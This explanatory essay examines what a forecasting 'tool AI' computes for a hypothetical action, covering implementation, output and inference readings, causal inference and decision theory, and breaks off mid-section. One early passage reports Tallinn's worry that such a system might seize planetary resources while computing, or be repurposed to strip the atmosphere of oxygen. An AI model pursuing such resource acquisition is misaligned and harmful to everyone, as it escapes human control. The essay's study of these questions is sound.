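# What a Prediction System Is Asked When It Is Asked About an Action: Human Choices, Its Own Output, and Inferences About the World

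## What does it mean to ask a prediction system about an action?

A prediction system here means a computer program that takes in data about the world and a description of an action, and forecasts what would happen if someone took that action. People already use navigation apps to forecast how long a drive will take by a given road, and clinical models to forecast how a patient will fare on a given drug. Some writers on AI safety have proposed building far more capable AI that would only make forecasts, which people would read before deciding what to do. A program that only prints answers seems to have fewer ways of causing harm than one that carries out its own plans.

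The proposal depends on the phrase "if someone took that action", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that people carry out the action, whatever they would otherwise have done. It can mean that the program's own calculation favours the action. Or it can mean that the program receives the information that people have chosen the action, including everything their choice reveals about their situation. A program has to compute something definite, and a forecast that is right under one of these meanings can be wrong under another.

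### Karnofsky's program

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He debated its work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who thought the work valuable. They published a paraphrased transcript of their 10 May phone call, along with the emails they exchanged until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

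On the phone, Karnofsky suggested what seemed to him an obvious alternative to an AI that acts. If engineers can design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they can design it to only report the results. Tallinn answered that the machine might do damage while calculating, for instance by turning the whole planet into computing hardware to reach or check its answer. Karnofsky replied by email with a comparison to arithmetic. Once people understood how to mechanise arithmetic, computers overtook humans at it almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. He suggested that a good enough understanding of how to turn data into predictions might bring similar progress in prediction.

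Tallinn then suggested that an oracle capable of improving itself would need some protective mechanism to hold it back. Karnofsky saw no need for one, because the program he had in mind was this:

```
$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The dollar signs mark variables. The program passes data and a possible action to a function, stores the result, and prints it. All the difficulty is in `prediction_function`. In this report, "prediction function" means any procedure that takes data and a possible action and returns the expected outcome.

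These two lines evaluate one action but do not choose an action. A few days later Karnofsky compared his idea to Google Maps, where the user enters a destination, sees a route and where it leads, changes the constraints if the route looks wrong, and drives the car themselves. On 18 May he wrote out a longer program for what he called the "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle almost any intellectual task):

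1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Karnofsky assumed no more than a human-level grasp of what the speaker wants.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` This opens a loop, so that the program goes through a list of candidate actions one at a time. The list does not change during the run, and neither does the data.
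3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` For the action at hand, the program computes what would come of it.
4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` The predicted outcome gets its score.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` When the score beats the best one so far, the program stores the new score and the new action as the leaders. Otherwise it moves on.
6. `report($leading_action);` After the loop has finished, the program displays the winner. Karnofsky pictured a map-like screen that splits the action into parts and gives predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

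Karnofsky said that only the prediction function had to do anything that people and computers of the day could not. The rest is bookkeeping, except for working out what the user wants. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions would concern him, and on 25 May Tallinn named `prediction_function`.

His reasons had to do with power and side effects. He wanted to know what would stop a machine from causing harm while it worked on a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation). He also worried that someone could attach a short "master" program to the function and query it repeatedly for the best data to send to the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. In June he compared the function to a rug that hides every unsolved problem. Karnofsky did not see the problem. He saw the function as a formula that takes an action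 and some data in digital form and returns a prediction, much as people estimate the consequences of an act without performing it.

So the two men argued about whether running the function could do damage. They hardly discussed the separate question of what the function should return for a given action, assuming it runs harmlessly.

### Tools, oracles and agents

A year later, Karnofsky turned the idea into a public criticism of the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A user of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and people still use its vocabulary. A tool AI computes which action would best serve some goal, then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. People then decide whether to act. An agent does the same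 computation, then takes the action itself. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions.

By that definition a tool AI is one sort of oracle, and Karnofsky described his program that way in the emails of 2011. By 2012 he wanted to keep the two apart, because he had come to read the institute's papers as treating an oracle as a confined agent with a drive of its own, whereas a tool in his sense has no drive. Whether or not this difference makes a tool safer, it does not affect the prediction step. Karnofsky wrote two-step instructions for a tool and for an agent, and the first step is the same in both: calculate the best action from an existing data set. Any vagueness about what that calculation means therefore applies to both.

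Karnofsky also insisted that a tool takes its data set as given and does not gather more on its own initiative. This can cause trouble because the data describe a world in which nobody has yet taken the action under consideration. The function has to combine the action with the data, and there are two standard ways to do this. It can treat the action as one more observed fact, or as a change that somebody makes from outside.

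### Conditioning and intervention

A household barometer shows the difference. When air pressure drops, the needle falls, and a storm often follows. The needle has no effect on the weather. A causal graph is a diagram of such relations, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here it has three points and two arrows:

barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

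Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure is low on 20 percent of days. A storm follows on 70 percent of low-pressure days and 5 percent of other days. The instrument reads "low" on 95 percent of low-pressure days and 5 percent of other days.

Someone who walks past and sees a low reading should expect bad weather. Conditioning means updating one's beliefs on learning that something happened, and the notation P(Y | A) stands for the probability of Y given that A happened. Low readings turn up on 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23 of all days. Days with both a low reading and a storm make up 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.135 of all days. Hence

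P(storm | low reading) = 0.135 / 0.23 ≈ 0.59.

Now suppose a child opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger. The reading is low again, but it carries no news about the air. An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. On the graph this means erasing every arrow that points into the variable and leaving all the other arrows alone. The notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is P(Y | do(A)). With the arrow from air pressure to the needle gone, the chance of a storm is what it is on any ordinary day:

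P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18.

Both answers are correct, and both use the same data and the same understanding of the weather. The gap between 59 and 18 percent comes entirely from air pressure, which affects both the needle and the storm. When the variable on the left of the graph is a decision instead of a needle, statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, meaning that it influences both which action people choose and how things turn out. For example, if a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients, the severity of the illness is a confounder, and patients on that drug may die more often than others even if it helps every one of them.

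LessWrong writers tend to call all such questions "counterfactual", but causal statistics reserves the word for a further kind of question. *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals* explains the distinction with a medical example. The interventional question is what outcome to expect under a treatment, given what is known about the patient. The counterfactual question is what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, given the one they got and its known outcome. Answering the counterfactual question takes more assumptions, because one has to know the mechanisms by which causes produce their effects. *What is a Counterfactual* breaks the work into three steps: infer the background facts from what happened, change the fact in question, and work out what would follow. Suppose a barometer's needle fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if someone had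 held the needle up? The fall and the storm are both evidence of low pressure, and holding the needle up doesn't change the pressure, so the storm would very probably have come anyway.

Karnofsky's program runs before anyone has acted, so it has no observed result to reason back from. His "hypothetical action" calls for either conditioning or an intervention, and an intervention requires someone to specify what is being intervened on.

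### The question a commenter raised in 2012

A reader made that last point in the comments under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The commenter called the exchange with Tallinn required reading, copied out the longer program, and recalled the remark about the rug. One thing under that rug, the commenter wrote, is that the prediction function raises "very tricky questions" that LessWrong's posts on decision theory (the theory of how to choose among actions) had already identified.

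One possibility, the implementation reading, is that the function computes "if do(humans implement $action) then $outcome". The intervention is on what people do. They carry out the action regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen, and the function works out the consequences. Karnofsky's comparison to a navigation app illustrates this. When asked about a back road, the app would give the travel time for a driver who takes that road for no particular reason.

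The commenter's alternative was "if do(this computation outputs $action) then $outcome". On this output reading, the intervention is now on the program's result, so the function also has to predict how people respond to that result. If the app's calculation favours the back road, every nearby driver making the same trip gets the same result. Some ignore it, but many follow it, and the back road fills up. The supposition is also peculiar, because a program with fixed code and fixed data returns one particular answer, and supposing that it returns another means supposing that a piece of mathematics comes out differently from the way it does. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay about a theory of choice that relies on such suppositions, criticises the theory's proponents, Yudkowsky and Soares, for not explaining how to compute probabilities under them.

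The commenter also asked whether the function takes account of "inferences about the state of the world given that humans eventually take $action". This inference reading conditions on the human choice, just as one would condition on a barometer reading. Drivers seldom leave a main road for a back road without a reason, so a forecaster who learns that they did should think an accident on the main road more likely, and with it heavy traffic throughout the neighbourhood. The expected time for the back road therefore goes up, even though the drivers' choice of that road did not cause the accident.

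The commenter left the list open and doubted that moving from an agent to a tool would remove the problem. Armstrong (2012) touched on the same problem in a short passage on counterfactuals in *Tools versus agents*. He wrote that LessWrong's contributors were having great difficulty defining counterfactuals properly, and that without a good definition a tool AI could produce nonsense.

Karnofsky's words do not settle which reading he meant. When he described the map-like display, he spoke of the outcomes of "your following those instructions", which sounds like the implementation reading. But he also described the prediction function as a very powerful version of the human ability to get from data to predictions, and most data about human action record what happened when people had their own reasons for acting. A function that only extends the patterns in such data conditions on the choice,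 including the reasons for it. To predict the effect of the action itself, the function also needs either the causal graph or data from experiments that assigned actions at random.

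## What are the three readings, and how far apart are their answers?

One causal graph is enough to turn the three readings into formulas. It has four variables. S is the hidden state of the world, which people may notice but the system cannot see. R is the system's report, meaning the action it recommends. A is the action people take, and Y is the outcome. The arrows are:

S → A, R → A, S → Y, A → Y

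People respond to what they notice and to what the system prints. The outcome depends on the state of the world, S, and on what people did about it. S affects both the action and the outcome, so it is a confounder.

Some cases need a fifth arrow, R → Y, because the report affects the outcome other than through A. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws an arrow from a question-answering system's answer to the state of the world, because traders who read a share-price forecast may move the price. The formulas below omit this arrow.

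In the formulas, lower-case letters stand for particular values, and Σ_s means adding up over all possible states. On the implementation reading, people take action a in every state, so each state keeps its ordinary probability:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_s P(s) × P(Y | a, s)

On the output reading, the report names action a, and people then do something, b, which may or may not be a:

P(Y | do(R = a)) = Σ_s P(s) × Σ_b P(A = b | s, R = a) × P(Y | b, s)

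This formula sets aside the oddity of supposing that a fixed calculation gives another result, and treats the report as an ordinary event.

On the inference reading, the system learns that people took action a and revises its beliefs about the state:

P(Y | A = a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × P(Y | a, s)

This differs from the implementation formula in one place: P(s | a) has replaced P(s).

### Flushing the pipes

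Suppose a town's officials can flush its water system. The pipes are contaminated with probability 0.2. The officials can detect contamination, but the prediction system only knows how common it is. The chance of a good outcome, with invented numbers, is:

| | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flush | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| No flush | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Flushing helps a great deal when the pipes are contaminated and does slight harm when they are clean.

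The implementation reading averages each row, using the ordinary chance of contamination:

- Flush: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.14 + 0.76 = 0.90
- No flush: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86

The output reading also needs to know how officials respond to the report. Suppose they always obey "flush", but override "no flush" when they detect contamination. A "flush" report then leads to a flush in both states. A "no flush" report leads to a flush if the pipes are contaminated and to no flush if they are clean:

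- Report "flush": 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90
- Report "no flush": 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.94

For the inference reading, suppose the town has records from before it had the system. In those days the officials flushed in 90 percent of contaminated cases and 10 percent of clean ones. Flushes with contamination therefore make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all cases, and flushes without it make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Together they make up 0.26, so

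P(contaminated | flush) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.692.

The remaining 0.74 of cases had no flush. Only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of all cases were contaminated and unflushed, so

P(contaminated | no flush) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

The chances of a good outcome follow:

- Flush: 0.692 × 0.70 + 0.308 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78
- No flush: 0.027 × 0.30 + 0.973 × 1.00 ≈ 0.98

| Reading | Flush | No flush | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
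| Implementation | 0.90 | 0.86 | Flush |
| Output | 0.90 | 0.94 | No flush |
| Inference | 0.78 | 0.98 | No flush |

### Why the rankings differ

The output reading favours "no flush" because that report lets the officials act on what they know. They then flush exactly when the pipes are contaminated, which is the best anyone can do here. The gain over never flushing is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.08, which is the whole difference between 0.86 and 0.94. If the report is "flush", the officials obey it even when they can tell the pipes are clean.

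So a system can answer the implementation question perfectly and still, by printing the action that scores best, leave the town worse off than it would be without the system. Before they had the system, the officials got a good outcome with probability 0.26 × 0.777 + 0.74 × 0.981 ≈ 0.93. If the system prints "flush" and they obey, that probability drops to 0.90.

This depends on how willing the officials are to overrule the system. If they override "no flush" in a fraction q of contaminated cases, reporting "no flush" yields 0.86 + 0.08q, which beats "flush" only when q is above one half. If the officials never override it, q is zero and the output reading gives the same answers as the implementation reading.

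The same distinction between advice and action arises in medical trials. *Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials Testing Changes in Daily Water Intake*, a review of trials on drinking more water, points out that the trials could not guarantee that people followed the recommendation they were given. Such a trial measures the effect of the advice, which may be smaller than the effect of drinking more water.

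The inference reading also ranks "no flush" higher, but for a bad reason. In the records, flushing is a sign of contamination, and contamination makes outcomes worse. The formula therefore attributes the harm from contamination to flushing, the action people took against it. If flushing were harmless in clean pipes, with a 1.00 chance of a good outcome there instead of 0.95, it would never be worse than leaving the pipes alone. The implementation reading would then rank flushing higher, by 0.94 to 0.86, but the inference reading would still rank not flushing higher, by about 0.98 to 0.79.

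Pearl gives a similar example in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. People who chose actions this way would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. Philosophers dispute some special cases, such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already acted on a prediction of the choice, but nothing like that happens in the water system.

In the example, a "no flush" report based on the inference reading does no damage only because the officials override it when they need to. If they came to trust the system and stopped overriding it, they would leave contaminated pipes alone, and the chance of a good outcome would be 0.86, not the 0.98 in the forecast.

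### The inference reading in a language model

A real system can end up with the inference reading without anyone choosing it. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play a grocery shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked about 1,000 people in the United States, assigning the prices at random. The people bought less as the price went up, but the simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices and less at both ends, even after the researchers left out the price of zero.

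Before making this comparison, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that such a question leaves open. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product. That is reasonable if the price is a clue about the shop, but it is a mistake if the aim is to find out what happens when the shop changes only that price.

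Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the wording. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price to $5, written here as P(Y | do(price)), or that the price happens to be $5, written as P(Y | price). If two questions have the same wording but different correct answers, no model can get both right, however capable it is. When the prompt explained that the price had been drawn at random, predictions improved in every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from another change to the prompt, which told the model to be an expert on customers instead of a customer.

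They also tried stating the background facts outright. But when they fixed the price of the competing product, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are rarely that attentive. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same problem in psychology experiments on language models, where the model builds a whole scenario around a treatment, but spelling that scenario out makes its details too prominent.

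### When the answers agree

All three readings give the same answer if three conditions hold together:

- There is no confounder. Learning what people chose then reveals nothing about the state that matters to the outcome, and the inference formula reduces to the implementation formula.
- People comply fully. They do what the report names in every state, so "the system reports a" and "people do a" come to the same thing.
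- The report has no direct effect on the outcome. If a "flush" report scares residents into buying bottled water, it changes their health even before anyone opens a valve.

Numbers can also cancel by luck, but nobody should build a system on that.

Meeting one condition does not help with the others. Suppose the town gives the system its own contamination sensor, which shows contamination. The implementation and inference readings now agree exactly, at 0.70 for flushing and 0.30 for not flushing. The output reading gives 0.70 for both reports, because the officials will flush whatever the system prints.

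Without a sensor, the system can still get the implementation answer from old records if someone recorded whether each case was contaminated. Pearl's formula divides the probability of each recorded combination by the probability of the action in that state. Contaminated cases with a flush and a good outcome make up 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.126 of the records. Dividing by 0.9, the rate of flushing in contaminated cases, gives 0.14. For clean cases, the same share is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.076, and dividing by their flushing rate of 0.1 gives 0.76. The sum is 0.90, as before.

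The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, explains what can go wrong with such a calculation. It works only if people sometimes took each action in each state. If the officials had flushed every contaminated system, the records would contain no cases of one being left alone, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The better the officials are at their job, the less evidence their records contain about what happens when they fail to act. The calculation can also go wrong because of a confounder that nobody recorded. Hernán and Robins stress that no test on the data can rule this out, so investigators have to rely on what they know of the subject.

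### What "humans carry it out" leaves open

The implementation reading supposes that officials flush on days when they otherwise would not have, so someone has to decide what those days would be like, even though this reading looks like the plainest of the three.

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of such suppositions. He held that "if A had happened, Y would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, Y happens in the ones most like ours. Suppose the pipes were clean one day and the officials left them alone. In one possible world, the officials flush the pipes because they noticed contamination, so their behavior is normal but the history of the pipes is different. In another, the pipes are clean and the officials flush them anyway. Choosing the world with contaminated pipes would bring back the inference reading. Lewis instead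 kept the past as it was and allowed a "little miracle" just before the action.

Pearl's version is the kind of intervention used in the barometer example. It replaces the equation that normally determines the action with "A = flush", which Pearl calls "mini-surgery" on the model. He shows that this matches Lewis's approach if worlds with the same history count as equally similar and share probability in proportion to what each had before.

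In the water records, 0.74 of all cases had no flush, so supposing a flush means reassigning that probability. Conditioning spreads it over all the flushed cases in proportion to their original probabilities, and the share of contaminated cases rises to 69 percent. Lewis's method, imaging, moves each portion to flushed cases with the same history. The 0.02 of contaminated, unflushed cases joins the 0.18 of contaminated, flushed ones, and the 0.72 of clean, unflushed cases joins the 0.08 of clean, flushed ones. Contamination stays at 20 percent, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.90.

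This specifies what happens to the past, but not who does the flushing or how well. Suppose an inexperienced crew gets a good outcome in only 40 percent of contaminated cases, instead of 70 percent. Then flushing yields 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.84, which is worse than the 0.86 for not flushing. The ranking has flipped within the implementation reading, even though the action is still "flush".

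In a surgical example from Hernán and Robins, two randomised experiments have identical patients and written protocols, but the protocol does not say which surgeon operates on whom. In one, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, nobody matches surgeons to patients and many die. Epidemiologists call the condition that rules this out "consistency". *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that, under consistency, the equipment, clinician or workflow used to deliver a treatment should make no difference to the patient's outcome.

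Even a detailed record of what people usually do may not reveal how they would carry out an instruction. Pearl imagines a town with three restaurants, where taxi drivers take 80 percent of passengers to the first and 10 percent to each of the others. If a passenger asks to go anywhere but the first, the other two might be equally likely. But the overall figures would be the same if one driver in ten were paid by the third restaurant and always went there, while the rest went only to the first or second. In that case, 90 percent of passengers who ruled out the first would end up at the second. An instruction such as "flush the pipes" also leaves choices to whoever receives it, so forecasting its result takes some knowledge of the people involved.

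In an invented example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, a "medium" level of total cholesterol can come from plenty of the protective kind and little of the harmful kind, which gives a 0.1 risk of heart disease, or from the reverse, which gives a risk of 0.8. A careful forecaster asked about setting cholesterol to medium could give the whole range, weight the possibilities by how likely each one is, or answer "can't tell". They call it misleading to give a single number without warning that it depends on how the level is reached. The short program that Karnofsky sent to Tallinn prints one prediction, so its designer would have to change it to allow one of the better answers.

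Whatever makes people act may also have effects of its own. If the officials believe the pipes are clean, they may flush them only under an emergency order, and the order may come with a public notice to boil water. The notice also affects health. Should the forecast include its effect?

Epidemiologists have debated this kind of question for years. Hernán and Robins hold that "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to have a value, because gaining weight by eating more can have different results from gaining it by exercising less. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, argues that a causal question needs reasonably unambiguous alternatives, which the question in his title lacks. VanderWeele (2018) attributes the ambiguity to not specifying the rest of the state of the world. Nobody can specify everything, and Hernán and Robins don't ask for that. For example, researchers studying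 running need not specify whether people run clockwise around the park. Experts have to judge which details matter, and they may be wrong.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that the effect of a state such as obesity is well defined. He takes do(obesity) to mean the smallest change that produces obesity, with diet and exercise left as they were. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had objected that people evaluating a policy want to know what would happen if it were really put in place, including its side effects. Pearl answers that a model can handle a policy that changes several things at once, provided the model describes those changes. He also argues that the effect of an idealised change is worth knowing. For example, the effect of smoking on cancer is useful for judging many anti-smoking policies, even though no policy can simply make everyone stop smoking.

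Cartwright's concern matters more for a system that officials consult before acting, because they will face the consequences of the order, the notice and whichever crew is on duty. Pearl's idealised effect can contribute to a forecast of those consequences, but the system also needs a description of how the flush would come about. If the input is only the word "flush", the system has to assume the rest, and the officials may be planning something else.

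## Should the humans' choice count as evidence about the world?

The inference formula is the implementation formula with P(s | a) in place of P(s). Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the role of P(s | a) in how a person ought to choose.

Both sides agree that a rational person maximises expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is in the chooser's own eyes, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The disagreement is about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory, which goes back to a 1965 book by Richard Jeffrey, uses the probability of each state given the act:

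V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal decision theory uses the probability each state has whatever the person does:

U(a) = Σ_s P(s) × u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. The states in the second formula must be things the act cannot influence, such as whether the pipes were already contaminated this morning.

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published 1978), start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. They call the two kinds of expected utility V and U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, V measures how welcome the news would be that one will do a, and U measures how well doing a would serve one's goals. If u(a, s) is the chance of a good outcome, V is the inference reading and U is the implementation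 reading.

Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, called Jeffrey's theory simple, elegant and powerful, but rejected it. The causal formula above follows Lewis. An earlier version used the probability of statements such as "if I took this bet, I would lose $100". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates a problem with that version using a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, even though it loses at least $99 either way. Lewis avoided the problem by letting each state specify the chances of the outcomes under each act. A prediction function that reports probabilities needs the same flexibility.

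### Newcomb's problem

The two formulas give conflicting answers in a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts how the puzzle reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published an article on it in 1969.

A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone or take both. The night before, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

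The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a player who is 95 percent confident in the prediction and cares only about money:

- V(opaque box only) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- V(both) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

For the causal formula, let p be the player's probability that the million is in the box:

- U(opaque box only) = 1,000,000p
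- U(both) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is £1,000 better whatever p is. With these sums, the evidential formula gives a higher value to taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

People who favour taking one box point out that those who did so nearly always left with a million, while those who took both usually left with a thousand. Their opponents reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. They also imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box, and who would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside.

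The textbook adds that the evidential formula has the awkward consequence of favouring paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal what is in the box unless the player pays £100,000. A player who sees the contents will take both boxes, and expecting to do that is evidence that the box is empty. Under this formula, seeing the contents is therefore worth about £51,000, while paying not to see them is worth £850,000.

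Philosophers have not settled the question after more than fifty years. Some have proposed alternatives to both theories, such as functional decision theory, in which the player considers what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different result.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Newcomb's game is hypothetical, but a medical case has the same structure. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking and cancer are correlated because a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but the false story is a useful example. Philosophers often call it the smoking lesion, because some versions replace the gene with a lesion.

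The textbook supposes that someone believes the story and enjoys smoking a little. Cancer costs this person 10 units of utility and smoking adds 1. They think 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers get cancer. Then:

- V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

On the causal formula, smoking is always better by 1, because in this story it has no effect on cancer. Stalnaker (1980) used a similar case to argue for the causal side in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972. He wrote that only "an ostrich" would perform an act because it is evidence of something good that the act does nothing to bring about.

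In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory by arguing that it doesn't imply that the person should avoid smoking here. The gene produces an urge to smoke, which the person can feel before deciding. Once they know whether they have the urge, smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene.

We can check this with invented numbers that fit the textbook's figures. Suppose half of all people have the urge. Of those who do, 90 percent smoke and 87.5 percent get cancer. Of those who don't, 10 percent smoke and 12.5 percent get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Overall, the cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80 for smokers and, by the same method, 0.20 for non-smokers.

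Someone who feels the urge should therefore expect cancer with probability 0.875 whether or not they smoke:

- V(smoke) = 0.875 × (−9) + 0.125 × 1 = −7.75
- V(don't smoke) = 0.875 × (−10) + 0.125 × 0 = −8.75

Smoking now wins by 1, as it does on the causal formula. The same is true for someone without the urge. This argument is called the tickle defence because it relies on a feeling the chooser can notice. Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem by assuming that anything that influences a rational person's choice does so through their beliefs and desires, which they can know by introspection.

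Lewis objected that people are not always like this. They may act on something besides their beliefs and desires, or misjudge how strong those are, and then the act can still be evidence of a hidden cause. Deliberation can also go wrong. Brian Skyrms modelled it as a gradual process and found that an evidential reasoner could get stuck, almost sure of taking one box. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) lets the reasoner keep learning about their own motives even when the two acts look equally good, and the reasoner then ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger grants that this can fail if the reasoner thinks the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide.

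### When somebody else makes the choice

A prediction system forecasts the results of other people's acts, so it is not in the position of the player in Newcomb's problem, and some of the arguments about that problem don't apply to it.

Suppose a bystander learns that a player has taken only the opaque box, and asks the system how much the player will get. The system should answer a million pounds, with probability 0.95. A causal decision theorist can agree. Stalnaker recommended taking both boxes, but he also thought that someone who had done so should bet against getting the million. He saw no reason for them to regret their choice, because a different one would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

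The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, similarly held that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for that person, to anything in the past, but that to somebody else "it can serve as a sign of the past". His claim about the chooser is still disputed. Isaac Levi went further and argued that people cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Under either view, an outside forecaster can still assign probabilities to other people's choices and learn something from those choices.

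The evidential side therefore has a good case when the user wants a forecast rather than advice. A life insurer in the fictional world of the smoking gene should charge smokers more, even though smoking does them no harm. Traders in decision markets, who bet on what will happen if someone makes a particular choice, are in much the same position.

Suppose the water officials still make decisions as they did before they had the prediction system, and a hospital hears that they have decided to flush the pipes. The hospital should expect a good outcome with probability 0.78, the inference figure. The implementation figure, 0.90, also covers flushes on days when the officials would have left the pipes alone. If the hospital relied on 0.90, it would prepare for a 10 percent chance of trouble when the real chance is 22 percent.

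The inference reading is also easier to compute. One argument the textbook gives for evidential decision theory is that probabilistic dependence is much better understood than causation. A prediction system can therefore estimate P(Y | a) by counting cases in the records, without a causal graph.

But to decide whether to flush, the officials need advice about what flushing would do. They should not use the inference figures, which would lead them to leave contaminated pipes alone.

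The friend who can see into Newcomb's opaque box is a better model for a system that gives advice. The friend recommends taking both boxes because that adds £1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A system that cannot see inside can give the same advice for the same reason.

### What the system has to know

The tickle defence depends on the chooser knowing about the urge. An outside forecaster who sees only that someone smokes should put that person's chance of cancer at 0.80. A forecaster who also knows whether the person has the urge should say 0.875 if they do and 0.125 if they don't, whether or not the person smokes.

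The contamination sensor made the two readings agree for the water system in the same way, but less information than a sensor provides can be enough. If the officials' only information about contamination is a laboratory report, and the system has the same report, their decision provides no further evidence about contamination.

Officials may also act on things nobody writes down. For example, an engineer might notice a smell, or a colleague might phone to say that people on one street are ill. The decision to flush then carries information the system doesn't have, even if it has every written record.

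A system that doesn't know the urge in the present case can still use records of it from other cases. Let z be the urge. Pearl's rule, back-door adjustment, gets the effect of an act a from such records in three steps:

1. P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | do(a)) × P(Y | do(a), z). This splits the cases by urge.
2. = Σ_z P(z) × P(Y | do(a), z). Making people smoke doesn't change whether they had the urge beforehand.
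3. = Σ_z P(z) × P(Y | a, z). Among people with the same urge, smoking carries no further information about the causes of cancer.

The name refers to paths in the causal graph that start at the act with an arrow pointing into it. Here the path is smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer, and conditioning on the urge blocks it. In general, z must block every such path and must not include anything the act affects.

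Without measuring the gene, we can use the numbers above to calculate that the chance of cancer if people are made to smoke is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.50. It is also 0.50 if they are made not to smoke, which is correct, since smoking has no effect on cancer in this story.

The calculation is impossible without records of the urge, even with more records of who smoked and who got cancer. The data would show that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers got cancer, but the same figures could arise in a world with no gene, where smoking itself raised the risk from 20 to 80 percent.

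### Models that take their own actions as evidence

So far, the people have acted for their own reasons. An act with some other origin may not be evidence about the state of the world. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* describes a program that watches someone and infers their plans. In one example, a first act fits two plans equally well, and a second act fits only one of them. When the person performs the second act, the probability of the other plan drops from 0.67 to 0.33. When the program performs that act itself, neither plan's probability changes.

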